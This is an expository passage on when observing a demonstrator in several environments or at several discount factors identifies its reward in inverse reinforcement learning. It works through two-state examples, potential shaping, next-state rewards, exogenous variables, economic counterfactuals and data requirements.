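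The surplus equations can also hold when an assumption is false. Suppose the demonstrator has reward r but is twice as random in B, with λ = 2. Its advantage there is still 1/3, but it now heads for state 1 only 54.2% of the time from either state. The surplus equation still holds because the demonstrator behaves symmetrically in both environments, but an observer who assumes λ = 1 will infer the reward in the last row of the table, which penalises the demonstrator for heading towards state 1. With only two actions there is one surplus equation regardless of the number of states, but each further action adds n more, so the test is stricter when there are more actions.

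Economists have studied the same issue using dynamic discrete choice models. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that data on choices and states cannot refute the model without further restrictions. They consider restrictions based on changes that affect a person's future rewards but not their current ones. For example, researchers have studied how households respond to regulations that change only their future expenses. Such a change is similar to a second environment, because the immediate reward stays fixed while the prospects differ. Abbring and Daljord show that data can contradict the implications of these restrictions. They also show that, apart from values close to 1, such a restriction narrows an unknown discount factor to a finite set of values, though not always to a single one.

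Unknown discount factors cause a similar problem when several demonstrators share a reward. For rewards that depend only on the state, Yao and colleagues prove that if an observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits the policies or only one does, up to a constant, and it may be wrong.

Both outcomes can occur in environment A. Suppose two demonstrators have reward r and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. For a state-only reward, the advantage of heading for state 1 is the discount factor times the extra reward in state 1, so the observer sees advantages of 0.5 and 0.9. If the observer assumes discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, the first advantage implies an extra reward of 1 and the second implies 1.125, so no state-only reward fits both demonstrators. But if the observer assumes 0.25 and 0.45, an extra reward of 2 fits both.

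Yao and colleagues found that the problem was less serious in their experiments. With more than two demonstrators, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit. They conclude that the policies may be enough to identify both the discount factors and the reward in many applications.

### Numerical tests

Cao and colleagues tested their theorem on the randomly generated environment where one policy had not been enough to identify the reward. They kept the transition probabilities and added the policy of a second demonstrator with γ = 0.25, compared with 0.95 for the first. They used gradient descent, rather than solving the linear system, to search for a reward and two soft values that reproduced both policies.

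The search now recovered the true reward, up to a constant, from each of the same six random starting points. The remaining numerical error was about a tenth as large as the error with one policy. The theorem predicts this result for value-distinguishing environments, although Cao and colleagues did not check that theirs met this condition.

Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. In every one, the matrix had the required rank of 2n − 1 = 35, and solving the equations gave the true reward up to a constant. This supports the geometric argument that two environments fail to identify the reward only if they are related in some special way. But real environments often have such structure, so a test on random ones is weak evidence of how often the condition holds in practice.

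Rolland and colleagues' second test used a more structured environment, a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent could go up, down, left or right. With probability 1 − α it went where it intended, and with probability α it went to a random neighbouring cell. Each cell had its own reward, and the agent received a penalty of 30 for going right, 20 for going down and 10 for going left. They observed one demonstrator with α = 0.4 and another with α = 0.2, both with γ = 0.9.

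The rank condition held, and they recovered every cell's reward and every direction's penalty, up to a constant. The two noise levels work the same way as environments A and B. With more noise, a choice has less influence on where the agent ends up, but its penalty stays the same, so the observer can separate the penalty from the effect of where the agent ends up. The condition also held when both demonstrators faced the same noise and differed only in their discount factors.

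The sizes of these problems, and of the two-state example, compare as follows:

| Problem | States | Actions | Equations | Rank required | Surplus equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments A and B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cao and colleagues, random environment | 10 | 5 | 50 | 19 | 31 |
| Rolland and colleagues, random problems | 18 | 5 | 90 | 35 | 55 |
| Rolland and colleagues, grid | 100 | 4 | 400 | 199 | 201 |

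In another run, Rolland and colleagues removed the penalties, so that the reward depended only on the cell, but did not build this restriction into the method. The method still recovered the true reward up to a constant. With one environment, an observer would have had to assume that the reward did not depend on the action, but with two, the observer could infer this from the behaviour in both. All these experiments used the demonstrators' exact policies, so they confirm the algebra but do not show how well the method works with a limited record of behaviour.

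## Rewards that depend on the next state

Some preferences depend on the result of an action as well as the action itself. A plant owner might enjoy seeing a wilting plant recover, and recovery depends on how the plant responds. Such a preference requires a reward R(s,a,s′) that depends on the next state s′ as well as the current state s and action a.

In a single environment, this makes no difference to behaviour. The demonstrator has to choose an action before it knows the next state, so only the average reward matters:

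r(s,a) = Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) R(s,a,s′).

Cao and colleagues note that letting rewards depend on the next state adds no generality when the environment is fixed. For example, suppose watering a wilting plant revives it with probability 0.8, and the owner gets a reward of 1 if it recovers. The owner then acts as if watering a wilting plant gave a reward of 0.8 in itself.

With more than one environment, the average reward changes with T. If a fertiliser raises the chance of recovery to 0.95, the average reward for watering rises to 0.95, even though the owner's tastes haven't changed. Two environments can therefore have the same R but different r, while the linear system for two environments assumes that r is the same in both. Skalse argues that Cao and colleagues' analysis misses important structure because it leaves out the next state.

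### What a policy reveals about a next-state reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that, in one environment, two rewards lead to the same maximum causal entropy policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution, or both. Redistribution changes the rewards of different next states but keeps their average the same. For example, the plant owner might get 2 for a recovery and −4 for a failure, which also averages 0.8. If a transition never happens, redistribution can change its reward by any amount.

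With n states and k actions, R has n²k numbers but only nk averages, so redistribution leaves nk(n − 1) numbers free. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives the figure as n(nk − 1), which seems to be a slip. In the two-state example, R has eight numbers. Redistribution leaves four of them free and potential shaping two more, so the policy determines only two.

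This ambiguity can make it risky to use an inferred reward in a new environment. Suppose an observer of environment A infers that trying to move out of state 0 has an average reward of 0.5. Moves always succeed in A, so a successful move must have a reward of 0.5, but a failed one could have any reward. If a failed move had a reward of 19.5, the average reward for trying to move out of state 0 in environment B, where half of all moves fail, would be 10.

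*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities differ, however slightly. Redistributing reward in the old environment can give the affected actions any average reward in the new one. This is a worst case, and it requires extreme rewards when the probabilities differ only slightly. If 99% of moves succeeded in the new environment, a failed move would need a reward of about 950 to produce an average of 10. An observer who can rule out such large rewards faces much less ambiguity.

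### Being in a state and arriving there

Observing more environments can remove the ambiguity due to redistribution, because rewards with the same average in one environment usually have different averages in another. It can't remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping as long as the discount factor stays the same.

To see why, take any reward R and any environment, and let Q and v be the resulting Q-values and soft values. Now add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and guess that the new soft value is v(s) − Φ(s). The new Q-value is then

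Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ( v(s′) − Φ(s′) ) ] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The two terms in γΦ(s′) cancel for each next state separately, whatever its probability. Every Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s), so the soft value also falls by Φ(s), which confirms the guess. The policy depends only on Q(s,a) − v(s), so it stays the same. This holds for any T, so observing more environments with the same γ cannot distinguish the original reward from the changed one.

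In the two-state example, r gives a reward of 1 for being in state 1. When the bonus can depend on the actual next state, the potential that turned r into r′ in environment A instead turns r into a reward of 0.5 for arriving in state 1. Staying in state 1 counts as arriving again. The two rewards are equivalent because a demonstrator that arrives in state 1 will be there on the next step, and a reward of 1 on the next step is worth 0.5 now. Their discounted totals differ only by the reward for the initial state, which the demonstrator doesn't choose.

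In environment A, the reward for arriving averages 0.5 for moving out of state 0 or staying in state 1, and 0 for the other two actions. These averages equal r′, so the demonstrator heads for state 1 with probability 62.2%.

In B, moving earns 0.25 on average from either state, because it ends in state 1 half the time. Staying earns 0.5 in state 1 and nothing in state 0, so heading for state 1 has an immediate advantage of 1/4. State 1 is also worth 1/3 more than state 0, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/12. The total advantage is 1/3, so the probability of heading for state 1 is 58.3%, the same as for a demonstrator that gets 1 for being in state 1.

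An observer who watches both environments and assumes a state-action reward will infer r, even though the behaviour in A and B fits the reward for arriving equally well. At γ = 0.5 the assumption does no harm, because the two rewards predict the same behaviour under any transition probabilities.

For state-action rewards, shaping can include only the average bonus, not the bonus for the actual next state, and that average depends on T. The second environment could separate r from r′ because r′ is the average reward for arriving in A, and that average is different in B.

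The same distinction reconciles two claims that seem to conflict. Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, but *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that shaped rewards may no longer produce optimal behaviour when the dynamics change. The warning applies to inferred rewards that incorporate one environment's transition probabilities, as r′ does.

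Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a state-action reward is guaranteed to transfer to all nearby transition probabilities only if it is identified up to a constant. They note that their proof doesn't carry over directly to next-state rewards. The requirement would be too strict for next-state rewards, because a reward for being in state 1 and a reward for arriving there differ by more than a constant but predict the same behaviour under all transition probabilities.

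### When the difference affects behaviour

A different discount factor breaks the equivalence. If γ is 0.9, being in state 1 on the next step is worth 0.9 now, while arriving there is still worth 0.5. The three rewards give these probabilities of heading for state 1:

| Reward | A, γ = 0.5 | B, γ = 0.5 | A, γ = 0.9 | B, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being in state 1 (r) | 62.2% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 69.4% |
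| 0.5 for arriving in state 1 | 62.2% | 58.3% | 62.2% | 61.2% |
| 0.5 for choosing to head for state 1 (r′) | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |

To tell all three apart, the observer needs to see both the transition probabilities and the discount factor change. This complicates Rolland and colleagues' result that two discount factors can identify a state-action reward when the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose the demonstrator gets its reward for arriving, and the observer watches it in A with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Both probabilities are 62.2%, so an observer who assumes a state-action reward will infer r′ and wrongly predict 62.2% in B. If the observer had instead watched A and B with γ = 0.5, it would have inferred r under the same assumption and made wrong predictions for γ = 0.9.

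Even a tiny change in the discount factor can alter a demonstrator's behavior if the potential is large. For example, a demonstrator might get 50 for arriving in state 1 and lose 99 for each step it starts there. With γ = 0.5, each arrival is worth 50 − 49.5 = 0.5, so the demonstrator behaves exactly as it would under r. With γ = 0.51, each arrival is worth 50 − 50.49 = −0.49, so in A the demonstrator heads for state 1 only 38% of the time, compared with 62% under r.

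Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that the problem is general. Any reward has a counterpart that differs from it only by potential shaping at one discount factor, but ranks policies very differently at any other discount factor, however close. As with redistribution, the closer the two discount factors are, the more extreme the rewards have to be for this to happen.

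The equivalence also fails if the process can end. If it stops as soon as the demonstrator reaches state 1, the demonstrator can receive a reward for arriving there but not one for being there, so only the first gives it a reason to go. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* therefore requires the potential to be zero in states that end the process. A known deadline has a similar effect, because on the last step only a reward for arriving in state 1 gives the demonstrator a reason to go there.

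### Asking instead of watching

Other kinds of data can separate the two rewards without a change in the discount factor. Suppose the demonstrator also compares short pieces of behaviour, and the odds of preferring one to another grow exponentially with the difference in their total discounted reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that enough of these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, so even the constant is no longer ambiguous.

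The simplest comparison is between a single transition and no transition. In A, a demonstrator that gets a reward of 0.5 for arriving in state 1 would prefer the step from state 0 to state 1 over no transition 62.2% of the time. A demonstrator that gets a reward of 1 for being in state 1 gets no reward on that step, so it would have no preference.

It may be hard to put such a question to a person. Asking them to compare whole trajectories is more natural but less informative. If every trajectory starts in the same state, potential shaping changes all their totals by the same amount, so the comparisons can't distinguish a reward for being in a state from one for arriving in it, even when combined with observed behaviour. They can, however, rule out some ways of redistributing reward among the possible next states, because a completed trajectory shows which next state occurred, while the demonstrator's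 choice of action depends only on the average over them. A plant owner who gets 2 for a recovery and −4 for a failure waters the plant just as often as one who gets 1 and 0, but would mind a failure much more when comparing two outcomes.

### Rewards that no state-action reward can match

A next-state reward is a shaped version of some state-action reward exactly when it has the form

R(s,a,s′) = h(s,a) + g(s′),

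with one part for the current state and action and another for where the agent ends up. A payment of g(s′) for arriving is then equivalent to a payment of g(s′)/γ for being there on the next step. Most next-state rewards don't have this form. With ten states and five actions, R has 500 numbers, and the rewards of this form make up a space of only 59 dimensions.

Suppose the two-state demonstrator gets 1 for being in state 1 but loses 1 whenever it tries to move and fails. No choice of h and g can express this penalty, because it depends on the combination of starting state and next state. An attempted move that ends in state 0 has failed if the demonstrator started there, but succeeded if it started in state 1.

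Moves never fail in A, so the demonstrator heads for state 1 with probability 62.2% from either state. In B, the risk of failure makes it move less often. It leaves state 0 46.6% of the time and stays in state 1 70.3% of the time. The average reward for moving is 0.5 lower in B than in A, and no state-action reward explains both policies.

In general, if the average rewards are r₁ in the first environment and r₂ in the second, the right-hand side of the linear system for the soft values should be

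λ log( π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s) ) + r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a).

An observer who assumes a shared state-action reward leaves the term r₁ − r₂ out of the equations. If the reward is a shaped version of a state-action reward and γ is the same in both environments, a change in the soft values can make up for the missing term. Otherwise, the system usually has no solution, but the observer can't tell from the surplus equations that the reward's dependence on the next state is the cause.

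If the observer solves the system by least squares anyway, the answer may look reasonable. In this example it equals r up to a constant, so it omits the penalty for failure. In B, r predicts that the demonstrator will head for state 1 from either state 58.3% of the time, which is too high from state 0 and too low from state 1.

The observer could instead enlarge the state to record whether the last move failed. A penalty of 1 for failing then becomes a penalty of 2 for being in a state that follows a failure, which a state-action reward can express. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes that a task designer can always rewrite the reward this way, but that an observer may not have data on the extra states.

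Enlarging the state also makes the rank condition harder to meet. With four states instead of two, A and B give a matrix of rank 6, but identifying the reward up to a constant requires rank 7. The next state now records which state the demonstrator was aiming for, even if the move failed. A reward for aiming at state 1 therefore can't be distinguished from a reward twice as large, received one step later, for having aimed at it.

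Another option is to keep the original states and solve for R directly. In the example, A and B are enough to find the rewards of all six transitions that can happen in either environment, up to potential shaping, including the penalty for failure. To find the other two rewards, for choosing "stay" but ending up in the other state, the observer needs a third environment in which staying sometimes fails.

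Larger problems need many more environments. With n states, k actions and every transition possible, each policy provides n(k − 1) numbers, and identifying R up to potential shaping takes n²k − n. For ten states and five actions, the observer would need at least 13 environments.

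## Environments that cannot settle the reward

Randomly generated environments almost always satisfy the rank condition, but many real ones include something the demonstrator can't influence, such as the weather. Suppose each day in environment A is sunny or rainy, and tomorrow's weather matches today's with probability 0.8, whatever the demonstrator does. The state now consists of the demonstrator's position (0 or 1) and the weather, so there are four states.

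One demonstrator has reward r, which gives 1 for being in position 1. Another has the same reward plus 5 on every sunny day. The second demonstrator gets the extra 5 whichever action it chooses, so both head for position 1 equally often, 62.2% of the time in A and 58.3% in B. Observing them in a rainier climate, or in one where rain makes moves fail, would not distinguish them either.

### Variables outside the demonstrator's control

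A state variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the action or the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of environments can identify the reward up to a constant. This holds even if the variable influences everything else in the environment and changes according to different rules in each environment.

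To see why, add a bonus c(e) to the reward whenever the exogenous variable has the value e. In environment i, let C_i(e) be the total discounted bonus that the demonstrator can expect from then on. It satisfies

C_i(e) − γ_i Σ_{e′} P_i(e′|e) C_i(e′) = c(e),

where P_i(e′|e) is the probability that the variable changes from e to e′. The demonstrator's action does not appear in this equation, so the bonus raises the soft value and every Q-value in a state by the same amount, C_i(e). The policy depends only on the difference between them and stays the same. C_i may vary from one environment to the next, but the change in the reward is c(e) in all of them, so the linear system for the soft values cannot rule it out.

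If the variable has m values, at least m − 1 numbers remain undetermined besides the usual constant. In the example, environments A and B with weather give a matrix of rank 6, while identifying the reward requires rank 7.

This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as the demonstrators can't control the weather they get. It would matter if they could move to a sunnier town, because only one of the two would give something up to do so.

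### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in one particular new environment may not need to identify the reward. It is enough that all the remaining rewards make the same prediction there. Rolland and colleagues found an exact test for this. Let M₁₂ be the matrix in the rank condition for the two observed environments, and M₁₂₃ the larger matrix that also includes the new one. Every reward that fits the observed behaviour predicts the same policy in the new environment if and only if

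rank(M₁₂₃) = rank(M₁₂) + n.

The new environment adds n unknown soft values. If its equations raise the rank by exactly n, they determine those soft values and nothing else, so watching the demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward. If they raise the rank by more than n, some of the remaining rewards must lead to different behaviour in the new environment, and the observer could pick the wrong one.

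The test also has a geometric form. The rewards still possible after observing two environments differ by changes that are potential shapings in both. The observer can predict behaviour in the new environment if and only if all these changes are potential shapings there too. As with the rank condition, the observer can check this before anyone acts in the new environment.

When environments differ only in their discount factors and fail to identify the reward, they may or may not be enough to predict behaviour at another discount factor. In Rolland and colleagues' earlier example with three states and two actions, two discount factors give rank 4 and a third raises it to 8. This increase exceeds n = 3, so behaviour at the third discount factor cannot be predicted from the first two. They also prove that two discount factors are enough to predict behaviour at any other if one action's transition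 matrix commutes with those of all the others, meaning that taking that action before or after any other leads to the same distribution over states.

On a grid whose edges wrap around, going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up. Suppose the grid's sides are an even number of cells long and the agent must move at every step. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so the agent can't control which colour it stands on next. An observer who sees the agent's behaviour under two discount factors therefore can't identify the reward, but can predict its behaviour under any third.

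### Wind on a grid

Rolland and colleagues tested prediction on a 10 × 10 grid with wind. The agent chooses a move, and the wind also pushes it one cell. The state consists of the agent's cell and one of four wind directions, which makes 400 states. The wind at each step is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so it is an exogenous variable, and the reward can't be identified.

The researchers observed demonstrators under different wind distributions. Each new distribution reduced the ambiguity in the reward until there were four, and adding more made no difference. The reward inferred from four demonstrators still differed from the true one by more than a constant. But when the researchers used it to compute a policy for a new wind distribution, that policy matched the one for the true reward. In another test, with the wind distribution fixed, observing behaviour at two discount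 factors was enough to predict it at a third, even though moves on a grid with edges don't quite commute.

Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of distributions needed is linked to the number of wind directions. The two-state example suggests why. Suppose each day's weather in environment A is now independent of the day before. One demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for being in position 1 in any weather, while another gets 2 for being there on sunny days and 0 on rainy ones. If half of all days are sunny, both rewards average 1. Only the average matters, because the demonstrators choose their next position before they know the next day's weather, so each heads for position 1 with probability 62.2%. If 80% of days are sunny, the second reward averages 1.6 and the second demonstrator's probability rises to 69.0%, while the first demonstrator behaves as before.

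With two kinds of weather, two different distributions are enough to predict behaviour under any mixture of sun and rain. With four wind directions, it takes four distributions, as long as none is redundant, for example by being a mixture of the others.

These predictions cover only changes in the weather. Rewards r and r′ both predict 62.2% in environment A however often it rains, because the weather there doesn't alter the effect of "stay" or "move". An observer who had seen A in every climate still couldn't predict what the demonstrator would do in B, where moves are unreliable.

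### Investment by a firm

Exogenous variables are common in economics, where a firm or household usually has to take market conditions as given. Rolland and colleagues' second case is a standard model of investment, which they call Strebulaev-Whited after the authors of a survey of such models. A firm has capital k and productivity z, and chooses a rate of investment a. Its capital and productivity then change according to

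k′ = (1 − δ)k + ak

log z′ = ρ log z + ε,

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out, ρ is how strongly productivity persists, and ε is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The firm can't influence its productivity. With 20 levels of capital, 20 of productivity and 20 rates of investment, the model has 400 states and 20 actions.

The researchers observed a firm under two levels of volatility, σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.04. Identifying its reward up to a constant required a matrix of rank 799, but the rank was only 552. This leaves 247 dimensions of the reward undetermined, besides the constant. Bonuses for particular levels of productivity account for only 19 of them. Most of the rest are undetermined because the two environments differ only in volatility, and many different rewards produce the same investment as each other at both levels.

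Despite this, the test for prediction succeeded for a third level of volatility, where the inferred reward gave the same investment policy as the true reward. The paper gives the third level as 0.6, which may be a misprint for 0.06. If so, the prediction required much less extrapolation from the observed levels.

### A reward made of known features

The observer can also combine several environments with an assumption about the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), and no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The unknowns are then the 2n soft values and the d weights. Rolland and colleagues extend the linear system with equations that set the first environment's formula for the reward equal to θ·φ(s,a). If some weighted sum of the features is constant, the reward is identified up to a constant when the enlarged matrix has rank 2n + d − 1.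 Otherwise, adding a constant to the reward would break the assumption, and a rank of 2n + d identifies the reward exactly.

In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, with weight 1; its capital after depreciation, (1 − δ)k, with weight 1; and its investment, ak, with weight −1. The enlarged matrix had a rank of 803, the required 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovered the weights exactly. These features can't express a bonus for a particular level of productivity, so such a bonus is no longer a possible explanation.

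However, this result seems to depend on how the researchers divided capital into 20 levels. If capital can take any value, potential shaping with Φ = k adds

γk′ − k = γ[ (1 − δ)k + ak ] − k

to the reward. This is itself a weighted sum of the second and third features. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, for example, weights of 1, 0.79 and −0.1 lead to exactly the same investment as the true weights, at every level of volatility. Cheaper investment compensates the firm for the lower value of its capital. Assuming that both firms had the same discount factor, the full rank must come from rounding capital to the grid or cutting it off at the edges. An economist with the same three features and real data could find that the price of investment is impossible to determine.

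### Predictions from one environment in economics

Economists usually have data from only one environment and want to predict the effect of a policy. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which of these predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data. They call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual, and their model is the random-utility version of the maximum causal entropy model. Their main results for a reward of unknown form are:

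| Change in circumstances | Is the new behaviour predictable? |
|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to the rewards | Yes |
| Multiplying all rewards by the same known positive number | Yes |
| Removing an action, with the states and other actions unchanged | Yes |
| Multiplying the rewards of only some actions | No |
| Adding a new action | Only if its reward and transitions are suitable combinations of existing ones |
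| Changing the transition probabilities | Only in special cases |

If two rewards differ by potential shaping, removing an action leaves them indistinguishable, because they still differ by potential shaping for the actions that remain. Multiplying the reward for one action breaks this relationship. If the rewards for moving in environment A were doubled, the demonstrator would have a 43% chance of staying in state 1 under r and a 58% chance under r′.

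For new transition probabilities T′, Kalouptsidi and colleagues require the matrix

(I − γT_a)(I − γT_{a₀})⁻¹

to be the same under T and T′ for every action a, where a₀ is any reference action. This amounts to requiring that the old and new environments have the same potential shapings, so it is the counterpart of Rolland and colleagues' test for a single observed environment.

Many economists have nevertheless used such models to predict the effects of greater volatility in demand or prices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most of these predictions are identified if the assumed form of the reward is correct. Typically, one part of the reward does not depend on the exogenous variable, such as the cost of entering a market, and another is proportional to a known function of it, such as revenue. If the exogenous variable takes at least three values and affects revenue enough, the data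 determine the second part. The first remains ambiguous, but only through shaping that involves the states the agent controls. A change in volatility doesn't affect how those states respond to actions, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the prediction. Rolland and colleagues needed two levels of volatility for their prediction, but did not have to assume a form for the reward.

An application to American farmland shows that the assumptions used to settle the reward can change some predictions and leave others unaffected. Landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier study had set some of the switching costs to zero to estimate the rest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues supplied the missing information by using the resale price of land as a measure of its value to the owner, and they rejected the assumption that some were zero. Both versions of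 the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But when the researchers raised the cost of replanting, as a tax on fertiliser might, the predictions differed, in some cases even on whether landowners would plant more or less.

Predicting behaviour is also not enough to predict welfare. If the climate became sunnier, the demonstrator that gets 5 on sunny days would gain more than the one that is indifferent to the weather, although both would behave the same way. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the change in welfare can be identified when known amounts are added to the rewards, but that identifying it generally requires stronger conditions than identifying the change in behaviour.

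The data may limit an answer even when they don't determine it. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the range of outcomes consistent with the data. For a single number, such as the average effect of a policy on welfare, this range is an interval whose ends are the solutions of two optimisation problems.

### Choosing one of the remaining rewards

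Sometimes the observer has to act despite the ambiguity. Most algorithms return an arbitrary feasible reward and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, propose a more cautious rule. The observer first specifies the task and a loss L(r,x), which measures how bad it would be to choose x if the true reward were r. The observer then chooses the x with the smallest worst-case loss:

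minimise over x: max_{r feasible} L(r,x).

The minimum also shows whether the data are good enough for the task. If it is too high, the observer needs more evidence or has to accept the risk.

When estimating a number, choosing the midpoint between the lowest and highest feasible values minimizes the largest possible error. Suppose an observer has seen only environment A and must predict how often the demonstrator will head for state 1 in B. If the observer is sure that the reward is r, r′ or something between them, the answer lies between 58.3% and 62.2%. The midpoint is 60.3%, which is wrong by at most 2 percentage points. Without that restriction on the reward, any probability between 0% and 100% is feasible, so the midpoint is 50%.

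Lazzati and Metelli developed Rob-ReL, an algorithm that estimates how much better one policy is than another. It can combine nearly optimal demonstrations from several environments with comparisons between trajectories or policies. They prove that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies all the constraints by some margin.

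In one simulated example, an agent called Alice drove on a three-lane road and valued passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much more she would value a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Given six pieces of evidence about her preferences, the algorithm found that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the evidence did not establish which policy Alice would prefer. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, which had a worst-case error of 0.82, half the 1.64 possible with an arbitrary reward that fit the evidence. Further demonstrations or comparisons could narrow the range.

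Guarding against the worst case can be too cautious if the worst case is far-fetched. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over the feasible rewards. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is optimal for the average reward, which they call the centroid.

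The feasible set is unbounded, so finding a centroid requires choosing which part of the set to average over. A common choice is to limit every reward to between −1 and 1, but this gives some policies more weight than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. Limiting the soft values and the advantages of actions instead treats all the relevant policies equally. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, every feasible reward is λ log π(a|s) plus terms proportional to the soft values v. The limits on v are symmetric around zero, so these terms average to zero, and the centroid is λ log π(a|s).

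This is the trivial reward that fits any behaviour. An observer can estimate it from demonstrations without knowing the transition probabilities, and a policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. In other environments, however, it rewards repeating the demonstrator's actions regardless of where they lead. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the arrow actions, and their method produced policies that kept as close as possible to the original actions.

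In environment A, the centroid is r′ minus a constant. It is a sensible guess if, after allowing for the rewards of the actions themselves, the demonstrator is as likely to prefer state 0 as state 1. But people more often choose actions for their results. If the demonstrator likes state 1 and "stay" and "move" swap their effects, a machine that plans with the centroid will take the demonstrator to state 0 and keep them there. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier work found this reward could fail in new environments, and they recommend it only when the observer has no further data or assumptions.

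## Similar environments and limited demonstrations

The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. In practice, the observer has to estimate the policy from a limited number of demonstrations, so two environments can meet the condition and still leave the observer unable to tell a reward from its exact opposite.

### A reversed reward that almost fits

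*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The demonstrator gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, this probability is 0.25 + β if the demonstrator takes action 0 in state 0, and 0.25 otherwise.

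If β is zero, the demonstrator has no influence over its next state in either environment, so it acts at random. It would do the same if the reward were reversed, with −1 in state 1 instead of 1. If β is even slightly above zero, the rank condition holds, and an observer who knew both policies exactly could identify the reward up to a constant. However, the only evidence against the reversed reward is a small bias in one state. With β = 0.01, the demonstrator chooses action 0 in state 0 49.8% of the time, while under the reversed reward it would do so 50.2% of the time. The observer would need to see almost 200,000 choices in that state before the bias was two standard errors away from an even split.

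One way to measure how badly a candidate reward fits is by how much value the demonstrator's policy would lose if the candidate were its true reward. This loss equals λ times the discounted sum, over the states the demonstrator visits, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and those predicted from the candidate. For the reversed reward, the loss is zero in the first environment and about 0.0001 in the second. An algorithm that accepts any reward with a small loss could therefore return the reversed one.

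In a third environment, this mistake is costly. Suppose state 1 always leads back to itself, while in state 0 one action stays and the other leads to state 1. An agent with the reversed reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step. If it is equally likely to start in either state, its policy is worth about 4.81 less than the best policy by the true reward, which is worth 16.2. (The transition rule printed in the paper gives a loss of only about 1.1. The rule described here reproduces the paper's figure of 4.81, so the printed one is probably a misprint.)

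### The cost of a small difference

The two-state example shows how much data the observer can need when environments differ only slightly. Suppose the first environment is A, and moves in the second succeed with probability p (p = 0.5 in B). As before, γ = 0.5, λ = 1, x is the extra reward for heading for state 1, which the observer assumes is the same in both states, and y is the reward for staying in state 1 minus the reward for staying in state 0.

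State 1 is then worth 2(y − x)/(1 + p) more than state 0, and the advantage of heading for it is

L_p = x + 0.5p × 2(y − x)/(1 + p) = (x + py)/(1 + p).

In A, where p = 1, the advantage is L_A = (x + y)/2. Solving the two equations for y gives

y = [ 2L_A − (1 + p)L_p ] / (1 − p).

Since λ = 1, each advantage is the logarithm of the odds that the demonstrator heads for state 1. If it does so with probability q, an estimate of this logarithm from N independent choices has a variance of about 1/(Nq(1 − q)). When the true reward is r, so that x = 0 and y = 1, the variance is about 4.3/N in A, 4.1/N in B and 4.2/N if p is 0.9. The policies are about equally easy to estimate, but dividing by 1 − p magnifies the errors. With N choices in each environment,

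Var(y) ≈ [ 4 Var(L_A) + (1 + p)² Var(L_p) ] / (1 − p)².

For p = 0.5 this is (17.0 + 9.3)/0.25N, or about 105/N. For p = 0.9 it is (17.0 + 15.3)/0.01N, or about 3,230/N. Estimating y equally well therefore takes about 31 times as many observations if moves succeed 90% of the time instead of 50%.

With 10,000 choices in each environment, the standard error of the estimated y is about 0.1 for the pair of environments with p = 0.5 and 0.57 for the pair with p = 0.9. The rewards r and r′ have y = 1 and y = 0.5, so we can usually distinguish them when p = 0.5 but not when p = 0.9.

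### Principal angles

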